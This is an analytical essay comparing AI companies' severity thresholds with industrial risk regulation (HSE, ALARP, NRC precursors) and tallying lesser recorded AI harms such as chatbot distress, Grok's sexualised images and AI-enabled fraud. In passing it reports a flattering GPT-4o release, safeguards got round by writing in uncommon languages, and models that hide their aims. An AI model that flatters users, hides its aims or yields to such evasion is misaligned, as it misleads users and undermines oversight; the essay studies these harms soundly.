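Regulators of chemical plants and other sites with major hazards often use an F-N curve, which keeps the numbers that a matrix discards. For every number of deaths N, the curve gives F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill N people or more. In symbols, F(N) is the sum of f_i over all hazards with s_i ≥ N. For the three fatal hazards in the example:

| Number of deaths, N | Hazards counted | Events a year that kill N or more |
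|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 40.0021 |
| 2 to 80 | A, D | 0.0021, or 1 in 476 |
| 81 to 5,000 | A | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 5,000 | None | 0 |

Adding up F(N) for every value of N gives the expected number of deaths: 40.0021 + (79 × 0.0021) + (4,920 × 0.0001) = 40.66 a year, which equals 40 + 0.16 + 0.5. The curve therefore gives the expected loss and shows how much of it comes from large accidents. Applying a severity cutoff means looking only at the part of the curve to the right of S*. C is missing because an F-N curve counts only deaths.

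Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a limit of this kind in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements.

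The state AI laws use almost the same number of victims as HSE, though nothing suggests that legislators took it from there. HSE attached a frequency to its number, whereas a "material" risk under the state laws could be 1 in 50 a year or 1 in 50,000.

HSE told its inspectors of major chemical sites, in its since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, to treat the limit as one point on a line with a slope of −1. An accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare, so F(N) × N may not exceed 0.01. The limit for 5,000 deaths is 1 in 500,000 a year. Hazard A is at 50 times that limit, D at 16 times its own limit, and B at 4,000 times its own. These multiples only illustrate the method, because HSE set the limit for one industrial site, not a product with users all over the world, and warned that it might not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

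A line with a slope of −1 ranks the three hazards in the same order as expected loss, because the two rules are equivalent. A steeper line gives large accidents extra weight. With a slope of −2 through the same point, A would exceed its limit by a factor of 5,000, B by a factor of 80 and D by a factor of 26, so A would rank first. People who rank A above B may therefore accept all the same figures but think that a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths that occur separately.

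HSE has not been entirely consistent on whether large accidents should get extra weight. In the withdrawn guidance it wrote that recent research had questioned formulas that give them extra weight, and it told inspectors to go by expected loss of life. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgements about whether a precaution costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". HSE seems to have kept some extra weight for disasters, but as a judgement without a set number.

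### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE treats this as the same duty as reducing them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE divides risks into three regions. The operator must reduce an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits of the activity, barring exceptional cases. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. A tolerable risk lies between the two, and the operator must reduce it until it is ALARP.

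HSE's guideline figures are for one person's risk of death in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public: unacceptable.
- Between those limits and one in a million: tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable.
- Below one in a million: broadly acceptable.

Burnup and Smith, two industry consultants, say these figures are widely used. They add that HSE's boundaries are clear for individual risk but are only guidance for accidents that kill many people at once.

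HSE expects established good practice as a minimum. The operator must then ask what more it could do and why it has not done it. It must adopt a reasonable measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In its guidance on chemical sites, HSE valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. A measure can be required even if its cost exceeds its benefit, by a factor that rises with the level of risk. HSE mentioned a suggested maximum of 10 but said it was unclear how the factor should rise.

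At these prices, eliminating hazard B would be worth £66 million a year even with a factor of 1. Eliminating A would be worth about £0.8 million a year with the same factor, or £8.3 million with a factor of 10. An operator would have to consider both hazards and would spend more on B. Under a cutoff of thousands of deaths, a company could spend any amount on A and nothing on B without breaking its own rule.

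Individual risk alone, however, would put B well inside the broadly acceptable region, because B kills one user in 17.5 million a year. HSE has dealt with a real hazard of about this size. From 1994 to 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic and other gas use killed one person in 1,510,000 in Great Britain each year, or a little under 40 people in a population of about 57 million. HSE still took firm enforcement action and ran publicity campaigns, because some landlords were avoiding simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk.

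An average across all users can likewise hide a group at much higher risk. If B's 40 victims all came from one million users in a mental health crisis, the risk within that group would be 1 in 25,000 a year. That is in the tolerable region, where the operator has to show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further.

HSE also believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". The reasoning behind the AI companies' cutoffs is similar, but HSE uses extreme severity as a reason to forbid an activity, on top of a duty that also covers much smaller risks. A company with a severity cutoff uses severity to decide where the duty starts.

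### Hazards with no known frequency

All the calculations so far need a frequency, and nobody has a good one for the gravest AI hazards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three safety researchers at the University of York, explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a developer multiplies anyway and counts human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the expected loss infinite and every other hazard irrelevant. They suggest the ALARP principle as a remedy, since it lets a developer accept a remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

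The remedy works only if the severity is finite. If extinction is infinitely bad, then any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, and no cost could be disproportionate. Counting extinction as about 8 billion deaths avoids the problem. A chance of one in a billion a year would then mean 8 expected deaths a year, which an engineer can compare with other hazards. That count leaves out the future generations who would never live, and people disagree about how much weight to give them.

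Feakins and colleagues are also sceptical of cutoffs. An influential earlier proposal for AI safety cases covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal in a model becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide that. They point out that such definitions leave out the psychological harm a sycophantic model could cause. But their worked example is a safety case against "catastrophic impact", covering weapons and models that hide their real aims, so it doesn't show how a developer would handle a lesser harm.

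The Department of Defense says that engineers can't estimate the reliability of software from past data as they can for hardware, because most software is written for one particular use. Instead of frequency, staff therefore consider how much control the program has over the equipment, together with severity. If a program could kill someone and controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene in time, staff must do the most work, analysing its requirements, architecture, design and code and testing it in depth. If they skip any of this, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High.

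A chatbot that gives drug doses would probably belong to a lower category, for software that provides safety-related information to help a person decide. Because a wrong dose could kill, the chatbot would still need an analysis of its requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing. Some of this work would transfer poorly to AI, because reading a language model's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on the learned weights. Testing transfers better, and the standard requires at least some safety testing even if the worst possible failure is Negligible, unless the software plays no part in safety.

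## Recorded harms below the thresholds

The evidence on lesser harms from AI is more mixed than police counts of road deaths, which anyone can compare with a threshold. It includes a company's estimates about its own users, a campaign group's estimate of how many sexual images a chatbot made, complaints that fraud victims sent to the FBI, and databases of news stories. The companies and states that use numerical thresholds define them by deaths, injuries and money, so only the fraud figures are already in the right unit.

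### Distress, self-harm and dependence among chatbot users

The main figures come from OpenAI, which has a stake in them. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of three problems in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on 700 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
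|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one of these signs.

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations. Because the signs are so rare, small errors in the system greatly affect the estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.10% of users talk about planning suicide in a given week. If the system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of users, and almost half of the flags will be mistakes. But it would also flag 0.15% if the true share were 0.30% and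 it found only half of them, with no false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it must accept some false alarms to find enough real cases and warned that the estimates might change materially.

ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed a user who shows these signs. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and any product with enough users will have some users in distress. ChatGPT harmed them only if it responded badly and the response left them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

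On the first of these conditions, OpenAI published only relative figures for real use. It estimated that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a drop from 105,000 people a week to about 37,000 if 10% of people who showed suicidal intent had been getting such an answer, or from 10,500 to about 3,700 if 1% had.

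The results of OpenAI's tests are more specific. The company put together more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem and scored the answers automatically:

- Psychosis, mania and similar conditions: the previous version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 27% of conversations, and the new one in 92%.
- Suicide and self-harm: 77%, then 91%.
- Emotional reliance: 50%, then 97%.

OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rates would greatly overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Even so, the earlier version of GPT-5 failed almost three in four of the hard mental health conversations by the company's own standards. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model. They agreed on which answers were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

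Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards so that they would stay reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that its filter had let some content through because it underestimated how serious the content was. According to Bengio and colleagues, people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily, and heavy use is associated with signs of emotional dependence. The people at greatest risk were therefore probably more likely to have the long conversations in which the safeguards were weakest. In October OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

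The second condition, that the person ended up worse off, is much harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, and noted a lack of systematic studies. Some research suggests that chatbots can amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and some studies link heavy use with greater loneliness, while others find that the apps reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. A link doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, since lonely people may use the apps more. Chatbots designed for mental health support have also produced small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

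Press reports and lawsuits, such as the Florida case against Character.AI, record deaths one at a time. Bengio and colleagues report that some users have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, and that investigations into these cases are continuing. A court can examine the whole conversation and the circumstances of one death, which OpenAI's percentages can't capture, but a handful of lawsuits isn't enough to estimate how common such harm is among the millions of people who never sue.

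### Sexual images of real people

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Grok is made by xAI, one of the twelve companies with a frontier safety framework. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*), of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate covers 29 December to 8 January (Briefly, *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*), which works out at about 270,000 images a day, with one that appeared to show a child every 41 seconds on average.

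CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children implies that the sample contained only about 100, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

The estimate's broad definition of "sexualised" matters more than its sampling error. It includes people in underwear or bikinis, and the estimate doesn't separate edited photographs of real people who hadn't consented from pictures of invented people or users' edits of their own photographs. The intelligence company Peryton counted 199,612 requests on the busiest day, 2 January. That is lower than CCDH's daily average, perhaps because one request could produce several images or because Peryton counted fewer kinds of request.

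A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, had similar results. Computer Weekly reported that the group started from 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok, posted between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". In 81% of those images, the people appeared to be women. However, these tweets are not a random sample of Grok's output.

People stated the figure for children with more certainty as they repeated it. In December 2026, Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok had generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH had estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children. Its estimate was not a minimum, and it had not found that every image was illegal. Even if only a tenth were, Grok would have made 2,300 illegal images in eleven days.

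Surveys can count victims instead of images. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350 people) said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country with 10 million adults would have 220,000 victims. Such surveys miss people who never found out about the images and can include people who only suspect that someone made them. In Britain, 15% of adults say they have seen deepfake pornography, but that measures how widely the images spread, not how many people appear in them.

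The harm in these cases is usually distress, humiliation or damage to the victim's relationships and work, and rarely physical injury or a measurable loss of money. Abusers and blackmailers also use the images to threaten people. The harm doesn't depend on deception. Bengio and colleagues note that sexual images of children do harm even when everyone knows that AI made them.

Regulators have been quick to open investigations but slow to reach findings. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By October, it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators handled the reports. It also found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, and X has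 since changed its service.

The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X introduced a block on making sexualised images of people in countries where such images are illegal, and limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. These measures may not have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after Reuters journalists told it that they had not consented.

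The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, was also still open in December. Vergnolle points out that X's own risk report had rated child sexual abuse material as low risk. X therefore already had a legal duty to consider a harm that catastrophe frameworks leave out, and it still rated that harm wrongly. A rule that ranks lesser harms works only if the company's ratings are honest and reasonably accurate.

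### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud has the best statistics of the four, because victims can say how much they lost. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) involved AI in some way, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

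| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average loss | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 | 2.0% |
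| Impersonating government officials | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 | 4.3% |

Investment scams make up more than 70% of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI to vary their messages to each victim and to make videos in which celebrities or executives seem to recommend a fake investment. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but lost 39% of the money, an average of about $112,000 each. A loss that large can ruin someone near retirement, who has little time to earn it back.

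The AI total is probably too low. The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may have been involved. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, for example, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Someone who believed the voice was real has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. Many victims also never file a complaint, some out of embarrassment.

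The figure could also overstate the losses AI caused. It includes complaints that contain "AI-related information", and a scammer who promises profits from an AI trading program might not have used AI. Many of the scams that did use AI would have succeeded without it. If half of the $893 million would have gone to scammers anyway, AI caused about $447 million of the losses. The FBI's table gives the losses in cases where a victim reported AI, which could be higher or lower than the losses AI caused.

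The figures also do not show a trend. Total losses reported to the centre rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, but 2025 was the first year for which the FBI published a separate AI category. Next year's AI total will probably be higher, partly because more people will have learned to recognise AI and mention it.

### Errors and unequal treatment in ordinary use

Wrong answers are the hardest of the four harms to count, because often neither the user nor the company notices them. Health advice is the clearest case, since a wrong answer can injure someone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that had scored well on standard tests still gave answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous. Real interactions make the study stronger than one based on exam questions, because people leave out symptoms or ask the wrong question.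 But an unsafe answer does not always lead to injury, since the patient may ignore it or a doctor may correct it.

In another study from the same review, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so such tests can miss this problem. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o also did well on automated tests before its release.

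Users don't reliably catch the errors either. In an experiment where 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions, they were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Professionals can also come to depend on the tools. Three months after one group of clinicians began using AI to help find tumours, their ability to detect tumours without it had fallen by about 6%. Clinicians' reliance on AI could therefore harm patients who have never used it themselves. The study covered one kind of diagnosis, and the loss might be temporary or might not occur in other kinds of work.

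Unequal treatment means that a system works worse for some groups of people than for others, or treats them less favourably. An average can hide it. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1% of conversations in English and 5% of conversations in another language, which accounts for a tenth of its use. Its overall rate is 1.4%, close to the English figure, although speakers of the other language face five times the risk. Safeguards may already protect some groups less than others. Bengio and colleagues note that people can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. Someone in a crisis who writes in such a language may therefore get less protection without trying to get around the safeguards.

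The severity of unequal treatment ranges from an insulting answer to a lost job or inadequate medical care. Research on it has a partly separate audience. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, but the 2026 edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team describes its work as a complement to assessments of these wider concerns, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel. A government that relied only on the 2026 report would therefore learn almost nothing about discrimination, though it would learn a good deal about fraud.

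### What the incident databases add

The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are two public collections that try to cover all kinds of AI harm. Both depend heavily on news coverage. Bengio and colleagues used the OECD monitor to show that monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content, including deepfake pornography, have risen significantly since 2021. They caution that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from databases like these, not from systematic measurement or surveys of whole populations.

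A database built on news tends to contain what journalists find interesting. They usually cover a fake video of a famous actor but not a pensioner who takes the wrong dose of a common medicine, even if such dosing errors happen far more often. Shame keeps some victims of fraud and sexual abuse from coming forward, and institutions may stay silent to protect their reputations. The mix of incidents in a database is therefore poor evidence of which harms are most common.

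The databases also count events rather than victims. Grok's three million images could be recorded as a single entry, or as a few dozen if each article about a different victim got its own. Most of the 22,364 complaints to the FBI would never appear. A safety engineer who took frequencies directly from such a database would badly underestimate the harms that occur in large numbers.

Rising totals of reported AI incidents are difficult to interpret. If the number of AI users grew tenfold while reported incidents grew threefold, the rate per user would have fallen by 70%. Reports can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI or better at recognising it. The growth in AI-generated images and scams is probably real, since the tools have become cheaper and better, but the database figures can't show how much of the increase in reports is due to that growth.

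Evidence is so far scarce for some harms that people expected to be common. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread in the real world or more effective than manipulation by people. About 1% of the social media content that fact-checkers and others flag as misleading is AI-generated, and few people shared the material from the AI-assisted influence campaigns that companies investigated. Laboratory studies found AI about as persuasive as people, but in practice reaching an audience is often harder than writing the message.

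### The four harms against the thresholds

None of these harms comes close to a severity cutoff if each case counts separately. The table also shows what would happen if a company or legislature added up a year's cases, ignoring the other conditions in its definition.

| Harm | Typical severity of one case | One case over 50 deaths or $1 billion? | Yearly total over 50 deaths or $1 billion? | Yearly total over thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars? |
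|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, self-harm and dependence | From distress to one death | No | Possibly | Unknown |
| Sexual images | Distress and humiliation | No | Only if psychological harm counts as serious injury | Only if psychological harm counts as grave injury |
| Fraud | About $40,000 | No | Probably | No |
| Errors and unequal treatment | From inconvenience to one death | No | Possibly | Unknown |

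**Fraud.** The reported American total of $893 million is about 11% short of $1 billion and leaves out the rest of the world. Losses by victims who didn't notice the AI, or never complained, could easily make up the difference. A stricter count that included only losses AI caused might still fall short. Any reading of the FBI's figures is far below the higher threshold of $200 billion, since all the cybercrime reported to the centre, with or without AI, cost about a tenth of that. At $13 million per life, the $893 million is equivalent to about 69 deaths a year.

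**Sexual images.** Whether these images cross the threshold depends on the definition of injury, because there are already enough cases. If a regulator counted severe psychological harm as a serious injury, one such injury per 1,500 of the images CCDH estimated would amount to 2,000 injuries in eleven days. If it counted only physical injury, even thirty million images would add nothing to the total. The military risk matrix has a similar gap, although a stress-related illness that made a victim miss a day of work would put the hazard in its Marginal class.

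**Distress and self-harm.** About 1,050,000 ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries a year if it were responsible for one per roughly 20,600 of these users. It would cause 2,000, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands", at one per 525. These rates are based on a single week's users, and different people presumably show the signs in other weeks, so the rate needed over a whole year would be lower. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and the conversations keep some users alive.

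**Errors.** With 700 million users, a model would reach 50 deaths or serious injuries a year if it caused one for every 14 million users, and 2,000 if it caused one for every 350,000. Ordinary studies are too small to detect rates this low. By a statistical rule of thumb, if researchers observe n cases and find no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence). A study of 300,000 medical conversations that found no deaths or serious injuries would therefore rule out only rates above one in 100,000. If every user had one such conversation a year, up to 7,000 people could still be killed or seriously injured annually. To rule out 2,000, researchers would have to follow up with the users in more than a million conversations and find no deaths or serious injuries.

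## Whether small harms add up to severe ones or warn of them

A company that cares only about severe harms could still have reason to track lesser ones, because many small harms might add up to a severe one, or a small harm might be a sign that a severe one is coming. To add harms together, someone has to decide which cases belong in the same total. A small harm works as a warning only if it shares a cause with the large one, and in some industries minor and major accidents have turned out to have different causes.

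### One fault, many users

People who use the same model are exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 patients each ask a different doctor for the dose of a drug, and each doctor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal error. On average 10 patients die, and about 99% of the time the number is between 3 and 18, because the doctors' errors are independent. Now suppose all 10,000 ask the same chatbot, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has learned a fatal dose. The average is still 10 deaths, but either nobody dies or all 10,000 do. In practice some patients would notice the error, and the company would probably correct the model before all 10,000 had followed its advice.

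Both cases have the same expected loss. An F-N curve, which shows how often events of each size happen, would distinguish them only if the analyst counted all deaths from the model's fault as one event. If each conversation were counted as its own event, both cases would consist of single deaths, and a cutoff of 50 deaths would exclude both.

### What counts as one incident

The choice of unit can decide whether a harm passes a cutoff. Suppose that a model stays in use for 18 months, starting in January, and has three faults (all figures are invented):

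- A wrong dose for a heart drug kills 6 people a month until the company corrects it after 10 months, 60 in all.
- Advice to combine two medicines that interact badly kills 2 people a month throughout, 36 in all.
- Unsafe advice on fasting kills 1 person a month throughout, 18 in all.

The table compares the totals with the 50-death mark in the state AI laws, leaving aside the laws' other conditions.

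| Unit | Largest total | More than 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | No |
| One fault | 60 | Yes, for the heart drug only |
| One version of the model, with a new version every three months | 27 | No |
| The model, all versions together | 114 | Yes |
| One calendar year | 96 | Yes, for the first year only |

Even the model's total would reach 2,000, the lowest number OpenAI's "thousands" could mean, only if the faults were about 18 times as deadly.

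Counting deaths by the fault that caused them has the best justification, because correcting that one fault would have prevented them all. Deaths from car defects are already counted this way. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags. Few people would call the resulting deaths unrelated accidents, though the crashes happened one at a time over about a decade. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

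American courts have faced a similar problem in insurance, where a policy often limits what the insurer pays for each "occurrence". Most courts count occurrences by cause, but the wording of the policy matters. After two aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001, one jury found a single occurrence under some insurers' policies, and another jury found two under other insurers' policies. A court could also count by cause under the state AI laws, although California's legislators deleted broader wording that would have supported this reading.

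Unlike a faulty switch, which has a part number, a model's fault is a pattern that someone has to describe. The heart-drug error could be a separate fault, an example of a tendency to guess doses, or part of a broader tendency to state false things confidently. Under the broadest description, nearly all of the model's errors would count as one enormous incident. Investigators could instead use a practical test, such as whether a single correction removed all the errors. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would pass easily, since one release caused the behaviour and one rollback ended it a few days later. If 60 people had died because of that update, it would have been natural to call the deaths "a single incident".

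Counting harms by model avoids disputes about causes but raises the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. In the example, a company that releases a new version every quarter never passes 27 deaths per version, and it could lower that figure by updating more often, without making anything safer.

A yearly total is the simplest measure to calculate, but it depends on the number of users as well as the danger to each one. If two products each cause one death a year per 10 million users, the one with 700 million users would cause 70 deaths a year and the one with 70 million would cause 7. The total is useful to a regulator that wants to reduce overall harm, but one looking for the most dangerous product would also need a rate.

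### Harms that weaken institutions

Adding deaths together assumes that one harm has no effect on another. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI harms can also wear down the systems a society needs to recover. She counts both extinction and a decline from which humanity could never recover as existential risks. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Writers on existential risk usually imagine a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine instead, and she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

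In Kasirzadeh's account, different AI systems each cause trouble in one part of society, such as the job market or elections. The trouble spreads to other parts that depend on the first, and the effects reinforce each other. For example, a government that increases surveillance provokes resistance, then responds with more surveillance. As the disruptions build up, society becomes worse at correcting itself. She compares the process with climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas is minor.

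She illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust one another, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

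One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But the pandemic is poor evidence for an irreversible collapse. It killed millions of people, but most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections let countries share research and vaccines.

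The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that monitoring could identify critical thresholds and early signs of instability. Her reply is more a plan for research than an answer, because she leaves the value of any threshold to other work, acknowledges uncertainty about how the feedback loops interact, and proposes simulations that researchers have yet to run. A company therefore could not use her hypothesis to decide how many fake images are too many.

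Her scenario also depends on a trigger that is severe by itself. An attack that blacked out three continents would pass every company's cutoff, so safeguards aimed only at severe harm might prevent the collapse by preventing the attack. If the attack happens anyway, the lesser harms affect how bad it becomes. Suppose a blackout has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would kill 10,000 people in a country that trusts official advice, but 30,000 in one that doesn't. The loss of trust then adds 20 expected deaths a year (1/1,000 × 20,000), in addition to any harm it does directly. An ordinary expected-loss calculation that treats each hazard separately would miss those deaths.

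This reasoning supports tracking only some lesser harms. Wrong drug doses kill people but do little damage to institutions, while many fake statements attributed to officials might injure no one and still make the next emergency worse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. No one has shown that AI is already eroding trust on this scale, and evidence of widespread AI manipulation is limited.

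Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe short of an existential one. This version fits company frameworks better because their cutoffs are far below extinction. But a company mainly sees the effects of its own products. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of public bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI.

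### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that small accidents warn of large ones goes back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich of the American insurer Travelers published a ratio in his book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers concluded that if they reduced minor accidents, major ones would fall in proportion. By that reasoning, a factory with 3,300 accidents a year should expect 10 major injuries, or 5 if it halves its accidents.

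Critics have attacked both the data and the conclusion. Fred Manuele, an American safety consultant, looked for Heinrich's original records and could not find them, so nobody can check the figures. Heinrich also derived the ratio for similar accidents involving the same person, but managers applied it to whole companies with many kinds of hazard. Frank Bird, another insurance specialist, studied about 1.75 million accident reports in 1969 and found a different ratio, 10 minor injuries for each serious one.

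The ratio between minor and major accidents also varies with the hazard, as an invented factory shows:

- Cuts from hand tools: 10,000 a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is fatal, so 1 death.
- Falls from height: 100 a year, of which 1 in 20 is fatal, so 5 deaths.

If managers halve the number of cuts, total accidents drop by almost 50% but deaths drop by only 8%. If they halve the number of falls, total accidents barely change but deaths drop by 42%. A manager who watched only the total would choose to reduce cuts, even though reducing falls would prevent more deaths.

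An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had taken declining rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions, though slips and falls have little to do with whether a tank overflows. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took a drop in rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that its model was less able to help someone make a weapon.

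### Accident precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead judges small events by how close each one came to a particular disaster, damage to a reactor's core, and largely ignores how many there were.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they corrected the mistake in time. In 1978 a committee that reviewed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on reactor risk recommended that the agency analyse such precursors to severe accidents as they appeared. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted. The agency then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

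The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If something disturbed a plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that disturbance and any equipment failures. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A result of at least one in a million generally makes the event a precursor, though the threshold for disturbances can be higher to exclude routine shutdowns. A result of at least one in a thousand makes it a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

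As an invented example, suppose a plant has two backup generators that each fail 1 time in 100. If both fail during a power cut, staff restore power too late 1 time in 10.

- Power cut, both generators in order: 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000.
- Power cut, one generator already broken: 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000.
- No power cut, one generator broken for 195 days, with cuts every 30 years on average: 195/365 × 1/30 × (1/1,000 − 1/100,000) = about 1 in 57,000.

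Nobody is hurt in any of these cases, but each is a precursor on the one-in-a-million scale, and the power cut with a broken generator is a significant precursor. These calculations assume that the generators fail independently, while the NRC's models also allow for a common cause. The 195 days come from the NRC's list of 2024 precursors, which gives that period for an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York that leaked oil because of a failed gasket.

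The method helps with rare disasters because precursors are common enough to study. Analysts can add up the conditional probabilities over many years to get a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents to expect from such events, even if none has happened. The trend in precursors can also show whether plants are becoming safer.

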